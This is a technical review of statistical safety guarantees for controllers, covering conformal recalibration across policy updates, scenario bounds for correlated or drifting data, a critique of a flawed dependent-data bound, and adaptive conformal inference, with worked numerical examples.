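When a team improves a controller that is already in service, each new version must be safe before the team knows how it will behave. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for controllers that use an imperfect model of a machine. The controller changes a desired command as little as it can while keeping the machine safe, or making it settle at its target, for any model error up to an allowance e. The allowance determines the commands and therefore where the machine goes, which in turn determines the model error.

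In one example, a calibrated allowance makes a safe system unsafe. The state z must stay at or above zero and obeys ż = −(1 + z)u, where u is the command, but the model predicts ż = u, which has the wrong sign. During calibration, a constant command of −0.3 moves the state safely upwards, and the model error stays below 1.34 on 90 percent of runs. To compensate for an error of 1.34, the new controller issues large positive commands, which should raise the state according to the model but actually lower it. The model error exceeds the allowance on every run, and the state falls below zero with probability 1.

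The only random part of a scenario here is the starting state, which does not depend on the controller. The shift arises because the designer calibrates on errors measured along old trajectories and cannot run a new controller on the real machine without deploying it.

The remedy is a limit on how fast the error can grow. Assume that changing the allowance from e to e′ changes the largest model error on a run by at most κ|e′ − e| from any starting state. If calibration in round j gives an error limit q_j, the next allowance is safe when

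$$e_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|e_{j+1}-e_j|.$$

With κ = 0.3 and an old allowance of 2.0, the smallest allowance that satisfies this condition is 1.62 if the measured limit is 1.5, and 2.71 if it is 2.5. The controller with the new allowance is certified before its first run, at the chosen error rate and with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data. Finding the allowance by this formula requires κ < 1, and the proof that the allowances settle near a fixed value requires κ < 1/3.

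Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, 20 rounds and κ = 0.3. They wanted the allowance to cover the model error on 90 percent of runs. It did so on 66.8 percent of runs with a single calibration, 87.2 percent with recalibration but no κ term, and 99.8 percent with their method. No run hit an obstacle under any of the three, so the experiment supports the error limits but doesn't show a gain in safety.

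Each certificate also applies to only one round. With the δ of 0.05 used in the maze, the chances of a bad sample over 20 rounds add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that all 20 certificates are correct unless δ is smaller. The first controller has no certificate. κ has to come from knowledge of the machine or from further data, and the paper's bound on κ grows exponentially with the length of the run.

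Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that is already known to be safe. A policy here is a rule that chooses actions at random with known probabilities. They limit a new policy π by a cap c on its density ratio to the safe policy π₀:

$$\pi^{(c)}(a) \propto \min\{\pi(a),\; c\,\pi_0(a)\}.$$

Suppose the safe policy overtakes in 10 percent of cases and waits in the rest, while the new one overtakes in 60 percent. With c = 2, the two terms are 0.2 for overtaking and 0.4 for waiting, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 33 percent overtaking. This is 3.3 times the safe policy's rate, which is higher than c because of the rescaling. If 20 percent of overtaking manoeuvres fail and waiting is always safe, a 5 percent limit on failures allows overtaking in at most 25 percent of cases, which corresponds to c = 1.33.

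The designer does not know these failure rates, but does know how likely each policy is to choose each action. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the failures recorded in earlier rounds to estimate the risk at each cap. They start with a very small cap c, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it until the estimate, with an allowance for the unseen next case, would exceed the limit α. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most one half, the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α)s, where s measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one observation is replaced. With α = 0.2 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.24.

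This guarantee holds on average over possible datasets, without a separate confidence parameter. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. In a simulated search for useful molecular sequences, more than 80 percent of proposals soon became infeasible without a cap. With a cap, Prinster and colleagues kept the infeasibility rate under control. A moderate cap also improved the results, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts.

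The method is less suited to robots that act over many steps, because the theorem assumes that the situations in which the policy acts come from a stable distribution, and a robot's next situation depends on its last action. One could treat a whole trajectory as a single action, but the per-step ratios then multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 over 100 steps. Two controllers that always give different commands have no useful ratio. The method allows for people reacting to each action, because the recorded losses include their reactions, but not for people gradually learning what the policy usually does.

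### Which controller the certificate covers

The approaches differ most in whether the certified controller is the one in use.

| Approach | Main assumption | Controllers used along the way | Final controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Han | redesign is a contraction | certified only for the previous distribution | certified in the limit, but more cautious than intended |
| Binny and Dixit | two sensitivities multiply to less than 1 | no certificate | certified at the fixed point |
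| Tabbara and colleagues | fresh runs match deployment | no certificate | certified by counting failures |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | known limit κ on the growth of model error | certified from the second one on | certified |
| Prinster and colleagues | safe policy, known action probabilities, stable situations | certified on average, apart from the stability term | the same |

Certifying every round requires knowledge that data from one controller can't supply, such as κ or a policy already known to be safe. Teams without it can still recalibrate repeatedly if the early rounds happen where failures do no harm, such as on a test track. They can then freeze the controller and test it on fresh runs, so they don't need to prove that the process has converged. If the controller fails, the revised version needs new runs, because the old ones came from a different P_x and also influenced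 the design.

The fresh runs must include the reactions the controller will eventually cause. Pedestrians may take months to learn that a delivery vehicle always stops for them, and may then step out in front of it more often. A test in the vehicle's first week samples people who have not learned this yet, so its certificate covers the right controller, but under a distribution that will change as pedestrians learn.

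## Correlated samples from trajectories

A delivery robot that records its state ten times a second collects 953 states in about 95 seconds. The theorem requires independent scenarios, but these states are correlated because the floor, the payload and the people nearby hardly change in that time.

### Whole runs as scenarios

The simplest remedy is to treat each run as one scenario. The scenario δ then contains the starting state and the whole sequence of disturbances, and the constraint requires safety at every step. The gusts within a run can be correlated in any way, because the theorem doesn't restrict the structure of δ. Only the runs have to be independent. Predictive controllers, which repeatedly plan a few steps ahead, already use scenarios of this kind. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes each one as a sampled disturbance trajectory over the planning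 horizon.

The violation probability then refers to runs, which is usually what an operator wants to know. A 5 percent rate of unsafe states could mean that one run in 20 is unsafe throughout, or that every 200-step run contains ten unsafe states.

Restarting the robot doesn't by itself make the runs independent. If a team makes 50 runs a day for 20 days, runs on the same day share the same weather and similar tyre wear. If only the days are independent, the safe choice is to treat each day as one scenario containing 50 runs, which leaves 20 scenarios instead of 1,000.

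### Why stationarity and exchangeability are not enough

Engineers often have one long log and no way to repeat the run. They may then point out that the process was stationary, meaning that any two stretches of equal length have the same joint distribution. Stationarity is not enough for the scenario theorem. Neither is exchangeability, a stronger property, which means that reordering the sequence leaves its joint distribution unchanged.

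Suppose a sample consists of one scenario drawn from P and repeated N times. The sequence is stationary and exchangeable, and every entry has distribution P, but it contains only as much information as a single draw. Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, calls it the most extreme example of an exchangeable sequence that is not independent. If a designer sets a robot's rated load to the weight of the heaviest of 953 parcels sampled this way, the rated load equals the weight of the first parcel. For any continuous distribution of weights, V is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.05 with probability 0.95. With 953 independent parcels, that probability would be 0.95⁹⁵³, or about 6 × 10⁻²².

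Exchangeability is enough for the leave-one-out argument, so the next scenario in the same sequence still breaks the constraint with probability at most d/(N + 1). In the repeated draw, this bound holds but is not useful, because the next parcel is the same parcel again. The argument does not bound the probability that a new draw from P breaks the constraint.

In a more realistic case, a team picks one of two cities at random and holds all its trials there. If the scenarios within each city are independent, the theorem applies to the chosen city, and the certified 0.05 is a sound bound on the failure rate there. But the controller may fail in every scenario in the other city, so the failure rate over both cities, weighted equally, can be as high as 0.525. More trials in the first city would not lower this figure.

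By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of this kind, in which a component distribution is chosen at random and the samples are then drawn independently from it. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, prove that a learning guarantee that holds for each component also holds for the mixture with the same sample size, if the risk is measured on the component that produced the data. They argue that this is the relevant risk because future data will come from the same component. That is reasonable for a robot that stays in the city where it was tested. But a manufacturer that sells to both cities needs trials in both, and if it sells to hundreds of cities, the number of cities sampled matters more than the number of trials in each.

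### Mixing and effective sample size

The missing condition is that the process forgets its past. The mixing coefficient b(k) measures how far it has done so after k steps:

$$b(k) = E\Big[\sup_B \big|P(B \mid \text{past}) - P(B)\big|\Big],$$

where B ranges over all events that concern only what happens k or more steps from now. It is the average total variation distance between the future as predicted from the past and the future as predicted without it. A process is mixing, in the sense used here, if b(k) tends to zero as k grows. For the repeated draw from a continuous distribution, b(k) is 1 at every k. For the two cities, Shalizi and Kontorovich's formula gives 0.5 at every k, because even the distant future takes place in the same city.

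Dependence on the past fades if, at each step, the conditions stay exactly the same with probability 0.9 and are otherwise redrawn from a continuous P. The past is informative about the conditions k steps ahead only if no redraw has occurred by then, so b(k) = 0.9ᵏ.

In 953 steps, this process makes about 96 separate draws. Repeating a scenario does not change the solution of a scenario program, so the 953 steps support the same guarantee as about 96 independent scenarios. This number is the effective sample size. For the running example with 10 parameters and β = 10⁻⁶, the exact formula bounds the violation probability at about 0.30. Counting all 953 steps as independent would wrongly give a bound of 0.034.

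### Thinning a long run

In a real log the conditions change gradually, so nobody can count the fresh draws. The engineers can instead keep only m states, spaced k steps apart, and design the controller from those. If k is large enough, the kept states are almost independent.

To see how close they come, start with the last one. Given all the earlier kept states, its distribution differs from P by at most b(k) on average. Replacing it with an independent draw from P therefore changes the joint distribution by at most b(k) in total variation. Then replace the one before it, and so on. After m − 1 replacements all m states are independent, and the joint distribution has moved by at most (m − 1)b(k). Yu proved this in 1994 for blocks of data, in a lemma that Shalizi and Kontorovich restate. Since the loss from a faulty joint distribution falls on the confidence parameter,

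$$Q\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon\} \le \beta + (m-1)\,b(k),$$

where Q is the actual distribution of the kept states.

With m = 953, b(k) = 0.9ᵏ and an allowed extra loss of 10⁻⁶, we need 952 × 0.9ᵏ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so k must be at least 197. The log must then contain 952 × 197 + 1 = 187,545 steps. At ten steps a second, recording the log takes 5.2 hours, compared with 95 seconds for 953 consecutive states.

The spacing k depends only logarithmically on the allowed loss, so reducing the loss to 10⁻⁹ raises k from 197 to 262. How fast b(k) decays matters far more. If b(k) is 0.99ᵏ, k must be 2,058 and the log must be nearly two million steps long. If b(k) falls only as 1/k², the log must be about 29 million steps long.

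Thinning can also discard much useful information. The process with random redraws needs only about 9,500 steps on average to produce 953 separate scenarios, roughly a twentieth of what thinning requires. The bound is this conservative because it must hold for every process with the same b(k). *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* describes the same problem in learning theory, where the standard method multiplies the required number of observations by the mixing time. It proposes a different kind of bound to avoid this.

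Blocking keeps more of the log. The engineers divide it into stretches of a steps, use every second stretch as a scenario and ignore the rest. The ignored stretches separate the scenarios, so the confidence loss is at most (m − 1)b(a). With a = 197, 953 scenarios and the gaps between them take about 375,000 steps. That is twice the length of the thinned log, but V now bounds the probability that a failure occurs at any point in a 20-second stretch.

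The gap has to be longer if a scenario includes data from it. Liu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data*, use blocks to study decisions based on forecasts made from the previous l observations. Their confidence loss depends on b(a − l) because each forecast uses data from up to l steps earlier.

### Scenario theorems for dependent data

The bound for thinned data above is a direct consequence of combining Yu's lemma with the exact theorem of Campi and Garatti. An older scenario theorem uses thinning in its proof but gives a much weaker result. Calafiore and Campi (2002), in *Interval Predictors for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, fit the narrowest band that contains all the observed outputs of a system, which is a convex program with d variables. They prove that V is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

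$$\varepsilon\beta = \inf_T\left\{\frac{d}{\lfloor N/T\rfloor} + b(T)\right\}.$$

As in their 2005 result for independent data, N grows with 1/β rather than log(1/β). Their coefficient measures how much one observation depends on those at least T steps away. If it equals 0.9ᵀ, the running example requires about 40 billion steps, or 125 years at ten steps per second.

Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval predictor models*, obtain a logarithmic dependence on β for a narrower class. They assume that observations more than M steps apart are independent. Any d scenarios might be the decisive ones. After removing everything within M steps of those d, one can still pick at least W scenarios that are more than M steps apart, and all of these must satisfy the decision. Hence

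$$\beta = \binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{W}, \qquad W = \left\lceil\frac{N-d(2M+1)}{M+1}\right\rceil.$$

They define independence for pairs of observations, but multiplying the probabilities requires the whole group to be independent.

The design uses the entire log, and only the proof skips observations. With M = 9, the running example needs about 19,200 steps. Keeping every tenth state and applying the exact bound needs only 6,421 steps, but the design then ignores nine tenths of the log. In 2009, Campi and colleagues wrote that an extension to dependent data in general was not yet available.

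### A claim that dependence costs nothing

Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, claims that none of these penalties is necessary. The bounds in question use the VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways a family of decisions can divide scenarios into safe and unsafe. Lauer states that the standard VC bounds hold unchanged for dependent data, and derives the scenario sample size

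$$N = \frac{5}{\varepsilon}\left(d_{VC}\ln\frac{40}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\beta}\right)$$

for any stationary sequence and any decision that satisfies all the sampled constraints.

The repeated draw is a counterexample to this. For the rated load, the VC dimension is 1, so with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives N = 2,189. If all 2,189 parcels are copies of the first, V still exceeds 0.05 with probability 0.95. Pestov had already noted in 2010 that no nontrivial family of functions is learnable in the ordinary sense from such data.

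The error is in a step that is valid for independent data. The proof compares the sample with an imaginary ghost sample, whose entries are independent of each other and of the originals. It then swaps entries between the two samples at randomly chosen positions and assumes that this leaves the distribution of the comparison unchanged. Each entry has the same distribution as its ghost, but the assumption holds for many swaps only if the original entries are also independent of each other.

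If half of all scenarios cause a particular failure, the repeated draw has a failure rate of either 0 or 1, while a large ghost sample has a rate close to 0.5, so the two differ by about 0.5. After the random swaps, each sample is about half copies and half ghosts, and the two rates are nearly equal. The proof shows that the difference is small after swapping, but its inference that the difference was also small before is wrong.

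Lauer's second family of bounds, based on Rademacher complexity (how well a family of functions can fit random noise), relies on a different faulty assumption, that an average of n dependent values concentrates around its mean as quickly as an average of n independent ones. For example, the average of 100 copies of a single fair coin flip is always 0 or 1, so it exceeds its mean by 0.5 half the time, but Lauer's inequality would limit the probability of exceeding the mean by at least 0.4 to about 10⁻¹⁴.

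The preprint submitted to the French archive HAL on 20 March 2023 has no notice of correction or withdrawal. Designers should not use its sample sizes for correlated scenarios. A correct version of the swapping step must account for the dependence. Truong's *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* proves one for Markov chains, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current one. Its bound contains an additional term that involves n(1 − λ) instead of n, where λ approaches 1 for chains whose dependence on earlier states fades very slowly.

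### Estimating how fast a process forgets

Lauer is right, however, that mixing coefficients are often unknown and hard to estimate from the data. Samples in a log from one city can look independent even though b(k) is 0.5, because the log contains no evidence that the data could have come from a second city.

The same problem arises when a process does forget, but slowly. Suppose the floor of a warehouse switches between wet and dry with probability one in a million at each step. A log of 187,545 steps has an 83 percent chance of containing no switch. With no switch in the log, the process would appear to forget quickly, although the true b(197) is just below 0.5.

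Correlations are easier to estimate but can miss dependence between samples. For example, a wind may change direction at random at every step but keep the same strength all day. Its velocity is then uncorrelated from one step to the next, but a day's log tests the controller at only one wind strength.

It is safer to derive b(k) from knowledge of how the process works. If something redraws all the relevant conditions with probability at least p at each step, whatever happened before, then b(k) is at most (1 − p)ᵏ. The engineers still have to check that the redrawn conditions include those that change slowly, such as tyre wear.

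### Guarantees without a mixing rate

Some processes allow guarantees even though b(k) never falls. For example, a state between 0 and 1 might move halfway towards 0 or 1 at each step, depending on a coin flip. In binary, each step shifts the state's digits one place to the right and puts the latest flip in front. The later digits still contain the old state exactly, so b(k) is 1 for every k. But after 20 steps, the old state contributes less than a millionth to the value of the new one.

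*Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) covers processes of this type, in which trajectories from two different starting states move closer together at each step when they receive the same random inputs. It proves that averages over the data approach their true values simultaneously for all functions in a suitably regular class, even if the chain cannot reach every state.

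In the coin example, a margin gives a similar result for scenario programs. Suppose we keep only every 20th state. Each kept state is within one millionth of a substitute state with the same 20 flips but fresh random digits in place of the older ones, and these substitutes are independent. A design that is safe everywhere within one millionth of every kept state is therefore safe in all the substitutes. A VC bound for independent data holds for any decision that satisfies the constraints from its sample, so it applies to this design.

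Without contraction or a known mixing rate, there may be no usable sample size. For ergodic processes, in which the frequencies of events in one long run approach their true values, Shalizi and Kontorovich cite a result that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. They add that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no single sample size works for all ergodic processes.

### Restarted runs and optimization from dependent data

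To sample from the long-run distribution of a process they can restart, engineers can run it for s steps, keep only the last state and start again. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data*, call this multiple replication. They object that it wastes most of the data, is biased by the starting point when runs are short, and is impossible when only one trajectory exists.

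The bias can have little effect on a scenario guarantee. The kept states are independent draws from the distribution after s steps, so the distance between that distribution and P adds to ε but does not change β. In the example with random redraws, that distance is 0.9ˢ. With s = 66 it is below 0.001, so ε rises from 0.05 to at most 0.051. The 953 runs take 62,898 steps in total, a third of what thinning a single run requires. If deployment always begins from the same kind of start as the trials, the engineers can use the whole runs as scenarios, without a waiting period.

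Other work uses every observation from a single trajectory to optimize an expected cost. *Convergence of First-Order Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Dependent Data* (2022) shows that, if the dependence decays exponentially, an algorithm can come within ε of satisfying the conditions for an optimum using on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The previous result required ε⁻⁸. The error bounds in *Stochastic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2023) include the mixing time explicitly. These results describe how well an algorithm solves the optimization problem, but they don't bound how often the resulting controller breaks a safety constraint in a new scenario.

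### Long-run risk and risk from the current state

A guarantee from a thinned log applies to a new scenario drawn from the stationary distribution P, independently of the log. Calafiore and Campi state this explicitly in their 2002 theorem. The risk over the next few steps can be very different because it depends on current conditions.

Suppose a robot fails whenever its floor is wet, and the floor is wet 5 percent of the time, so V is 0.05. At each step, the floor's condition persists with probability 0.9 and is otherwise redrawn. If the floor is wet now, the robot fails at the next step with probability 0.905, and ten steps from now with probability 0.38. If the floor is dry now, the probability of failure at the next step is only 0.005. The certificate of 0.05 is correct as an average over wet and dry moments, but it is too low when the floor is wet and too high when it is dry.

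Researchers disagree about which risk to target. Zimin and Lampert (2015), in *Conditional Risk Minimization*, target the expected loss at the next point given everything observed so far, because the past contains information about what comes next. Shalizi and Kontorovich object that this target changes with each new observation and requires learning how the process depends on its past, which is much harder than learning a long-run average. They prefer to target the average loss across the indefinite future of the same run.

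For a controller, the choice depends on the decision the estimate has to support. A manufacturer that promises a failure rate over a year of service needs the long-run average. A supervisor deciding whether to send the robot out now needs the risk under present conditions, so the scenarios must start from similar conditions. If the floor is wet, only about one in 20 of the thinned states is a suitable starting point, so the supervisor needs a log roughly 20 times as long to get as many scenarios.

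## Environments that drift

An environment drifts if the scenarios stay independent but their distribution changes over time for reasons unrelated to the controller. For example, a delivery robot meets more wet floors as autumn comes, however it drives. Let P_i be the distribution i tests ago and P′ the distribution at the next use, with violation probabilities V_i(x) and V′(x). The certificate should bound V′(x), but every recorded scenario comes from some P_i.

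Gradual drift, such as tyre wear, slowly makes old data less relevant. A sudden change, such as a new floor coating, can make all of it irrelevant at once. If conditions recur, as seasons do, last winter's data may be a better guide to this winter than last month's. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) also distinguishes a single shift between calibration and use from a distribution that changes at every time step.

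### How far back to look

Suppose a finished controller has passed its last N tests without a failure. The probability of that is the product of the terms 1 − V_i(x), which is at most exp(−N V̄), where V̄ is the average of the V_i over the window. So with confidence 1 − β, V̄ is at most ln(1/β)/N. If the distribution moves by at most Δ in total variation per test, V′ exceeds V_i by at most iΔ. Averaging over the window gives

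$$V'(x) \le \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N} + \frac{(N+1)\Delta}{2}.$$

More tests shrink the first term but increase the second. The bound is smallest, at about √(2Δ ln(1/β)), when the window contains about √(2 ln(1/β)/Δ) tests.

If the share of wet floors rises by one percentage point every 1,000 tests and nothing else changes, Δ is 10⁻⁵. With β = 10⁻⁶, the best window is about 1,660 tests, which gives a bound of about 0.017. A window of 300 tests gives 0.048 and one of 20,000 gives 0.10, so a team with years of records gets a better bound by leaving most of them out. If Δ exceeds about 9 × 10⁻⁵, no window gives a bound of 0.05 or lower. Because Δ is the change per test, running four times as many tests a day cuts it to a quarter and halves the best bound, provided the tests remain independent.

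The team has to fix the window before seeing the results, or divide β among the windows it tries. It also has to know Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method for choosing a window without knowing Δ, and the method's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) also gives a method that compares window lengths without explicitly estimating the drift. Because both error bounds contain the unknown drift, the team can use these methods to choose a good window but not to work out what failure rate to certify.

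The formula doesn't help with a sudden change, because no small Δ describes it. If engineers know when the change happened, they can discard the earlier tests, but they then need 270 new ones without a failure to certify a failure probability of at most 0.05. For recurring regimes, they can label the records by regime and certify each regime separately.

### Designing on drifting data

The calculation is much less forgiving if the same scenarios are used to design the controller. The simplest approach compares the joint law of the N drifting scenarios with that of N independent draws from P′. The distance between them can reach

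$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\Delta = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\Delta,$$

and this loss falls on β. For N = 953 and Δ = 10⁻⁸ it is 0.0045, about 4,500 times the intended β of 10⁻⁶. At Δ = 10⁻⁵ the sum exceeds 1 and the guarantee is empty, although a finished controller that passed 953 tests would still have a bound of 0.019.

For a finished controller, failure in a given test is a single event, and drift changes its probability by at most iΔ. A controller designed from the scenarios depends on all N of them, so the comparison covers the whole sample and treats it as invalid if drift has altered even one scenario. This is far too pessimistic, since one altered scenario in 953 will rarely ruin a design.

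A different argument for convex programs charges the drift to ε. As in the proof of the exact theorem, the N − d scenarios outside the decisive set must all satisfy the decision. If V′ exceeds ε, a scenario of age i does so with probability at most 1 − ε + iΔ. Multiplying these factors, replacing each age by the largest possible average and adding up over the choices of d scenarios gives

$$\Pr\{V'(x^*)>\varepsilon\} \le \binom{N}{d}\left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{N+d+1}{2}\,\Delta\right)^{N-d}.$$

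In the running example with Δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives the guarantee V′ ≤ 0.074 at β = 10⁻⁶. Without drift, the same formula gives 0.069 and the exact theorem gives 0.034. Drift adds only 0.005 to the bound, and the other 0.035 of the increase over the exact theorem comes from summing over the choices.

*Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) also accounts for drift by increasing the error bound, and it does not require the problem to be convex. The sampling distribution stays fixed, but the rule that labels each sample safe or unsafe changes over time. The method chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. If past labelling rules disagree with the next one with average probability at most μ̄, the learned rule errs with probability at most 4μ̄ + ε. One factor of two allows for an unlucky sample, and the other comes from the triangle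 inequality, because both the learned rule and the next true rule may disagree with the old labels.

The required sample size can be very large. With an upper limit of μ̄ = 0.005 on the average disagreement and a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶, one of the theorem's two conditions requires at least 290,000 samples. Under steady drift, the average disagreement over that many samples stays below 0.005 only if the rule changes by less than about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per sample. The theorem also assumes a lower limit on the average change, and a smaller lower limit requires more samples. This assumption looks avoidable, because defining the unlucky samples by μ̄ instead gives a valid bound without it.

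### A neighbourhood that grows with age

Total variation is again a poor measure when every scenario moves slightly. Yan and colleagues instead assume a known function ρ(k) that bounds the Wasserstein distance between distributions k steps apart. The samples must be independent, but ρ can describe slow drift, rare large jumps or both.

Their program surrounds the scenario of age k with a neighbourhood of radius r_k and checks the constraint throughout it. By the same Markov argument that gave Campi and colleagues the term μ/R, a decision with V′ > ε fails somewhere in that neighbourhood with probability at least ε − ρ(k)/r_k. If the designer chooses among M candidate decisions and requires safety in every neighbourhood, the probability of accepting any decision with V′ > ε is at most

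$$M\prod_{k=1}^{N}\left(1-\left(\varepsilon-\frac{\rho(k)}{r_k}\right)_+\right),$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The full theorem also lets a chosen fraction of the neighbourhoods fail. For a continuous range of decisions, Yan and colleagues replace M with a covering number and tighten the constraint slightly, which requires the constraint to change gradually with the decision. Convexity is not needed.

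They suggest making each radius proportional to the drift, r_k = ρ(k)/θ, so that every scenario loses the same amount θ. With 1,000 candidate rated loads, ε = 0.05, θ = 0.02 and β = 10⁻⁶, 681 parcels are enough. This number doesn't depend on the speed of the drift, but the design does. If parcel weights drift by 10 mg per parcel, the newest parcel needs a radius of 0.5 g and the oldest needs 340 g. At ten times that speed the oldest needs 3.4 kg, and parcels that are no longer a good guide to current weights may determine the rated load.

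Yan and colleagues report no experiment on drifting data. Their only numerical comparison is for the case without drift, where their bound improves on an older one by many orders of magnitude at modest sample sizes. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) simulates a path-planning problem with changing constraints, weighting each scenario in proportion to its time step. The violation probability in the simulation stayed below ε as often as required, but the paper's formal results don't cover drift.

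### Ambiguity sets that move with time

A Wasserstein ball built from drifting data can give recent scenarios more weight. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) proves a concentration bound for such balls that depends on the drift and on the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted observations the weighted data are equivalent to. The paper also finds that triangular weights, which fall linearly to zero as the data age, outperform both a plain window and exponential smoothing across a wide range of settings.

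A short calculation suggests why, with effective sample size defined as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. A window of 1,000 equally weighted scenarios has an effective size of 1,000 and an average age of 500. Exponential weights with the same effective size have the same average age, but triangular weights over 1,333 scenarios have an average age of about 445. Under steady drift, a lower average age means a smaller mismatch for the same sampling error.

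The theory assumes the drift limits are known. For practical use, Keehan and colleagues suggest tuning them by how well the resulting decisions perform, but this has the same weakness as choosing a radius by cross-validation. Their experiments concern stock ordering, not safety constraints.

Old data can be as useful as new data if engineers know how the environment changes. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019), in *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes*, consider independent trajectories that follow a known differential equation from random starting points. They observe each trajectory at a different time and compute where it would be now. If the computation is exact, the results are independent draws from the current distribution.

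Errors in the equation or its numerical solution grow as a sample ages, and after time t they are at most K(e^{Lt} − 1), where K and L are constants. With the values Boskos and colleagues use in an illustration, K = 1 and L = 0.1, the limit is 0.11 for a sample one time unit old and 1.7 for one ten units old. The radius of the ball is the sum of a sampling term, which shrinks as older samples are added, and an average of these errors, which grows. Boskos and colleagues prove that adding samples is guaranteed to help only up to a finite number of samples. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) extends the method to noisy measurements of part of the state.

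### Regimes that can be seen and regimes that arrive

Sometimes a measurement shows which regime the controller is in. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the planner can observe a quantity such as traffic density, and they train a generative model to produce prediction errors typical of each value. The planner generates synthetic errors for the current value and uses them to compute how far other vehicles may stray from their predicted paths. It then adds an allowance for the distance between the synthetic and real errors.

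In simulation, a vehicle drove among two others in ten traffic environments, five of them unseen in training. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibration on a single fixed environment led to frequent collisions, and synthetic data without the allowance led to some. With the allowance, safety was nearly perfect and the prediction regions reached their 90 percent target in all ten environments. Replanning at each step reduced collisions even when the regions were too small, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that a guarantee holds.

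The guarantee requires a valid limit on the distance between synthetic and real errors, and a feasible plan at every step. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the distance from data in the current environment or, if there are none, from similar environments. The second option assumes that an unfamiliar environment resembles the ones that supplied the data. They report that generating enough synthetic errors takes less than half a second per planning step, but their simulated vehicle takes a step every eighth of a second.

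Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies environments that switch at random between calm and crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share π′ of future use, the failure rate rises by exactly

$$(\pi'-\pi)(V_{\text{crisis}}-V_{\text{calm}}).$$

The warehouse simulator underestimated the failure rate in the same way, because it sampled too few wet floors. Poudel also proves that when the training data contain no crises, every learning method has some minimum worst-case loss, no matter how many calm observations it has.

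On 25 years of data from ten stock indices, a penalty based on the actual future share of crises had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the increase in errors. A penalty calculated from the training data alone had a correlation of 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because both the penalty and the measured increase contain the difference π′ − π. The second may understate how useful training data can be, because the penalty uses the probability of entering a crisis the next day to predict the share of crisis days over two years. These can differ widely. A market that enters a crisis with probability 0.01 a day and leaves it with probability 0.03 is in crisis a quarter of the time. Even so, a training period with few crises contains little evidence about how often they occur.

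### Correcting the controller as it runs

Another approach makes no assumption about the drift and reacts to errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the size of a prediction region after every observation. Suppose a planner wants another vehicle to leave its predicted region at most 5 percent of the time, so the target error rate α is 0.05. At step t the region is set for a nominal error rate α_t, and then

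$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where err_t is 1 if the vehicle left the region and 0 otherwise. A miss enlarges the next region, and 19 successes undo the change. For every possible sequence of data, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès use, this bound is 191/T, so it takes 19,100 steps to guarantee an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target. The proof also requires the region to become unlimited when α_t falls below zero, so that another miss is impossible. A planner must then assume that the other vehicle could be anywhere, and may have no safe plan unless its own vehicle is already stopped in a protected place.

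The guarantee covers the average error rate over many steps, not the chance of an error at any particular step. A robot that misses on 50 consecutive steps in a storm and on none of the other 950 has an error rate of exactly 5 percent. In tests on stock volatility, Gibbs and Candès found that two-year averages stayed near the target even through the 2008 financial crisis. That is reassuring for a forecaster, but a good long-run average does not protect a passenger during the storm.

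Later methods react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods and adapts to the size of the shift, but its bounds translate into coverage only under a smoothness assumption. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past residuals as well, but its distribution-free guarantee still applies only to the long-run average.

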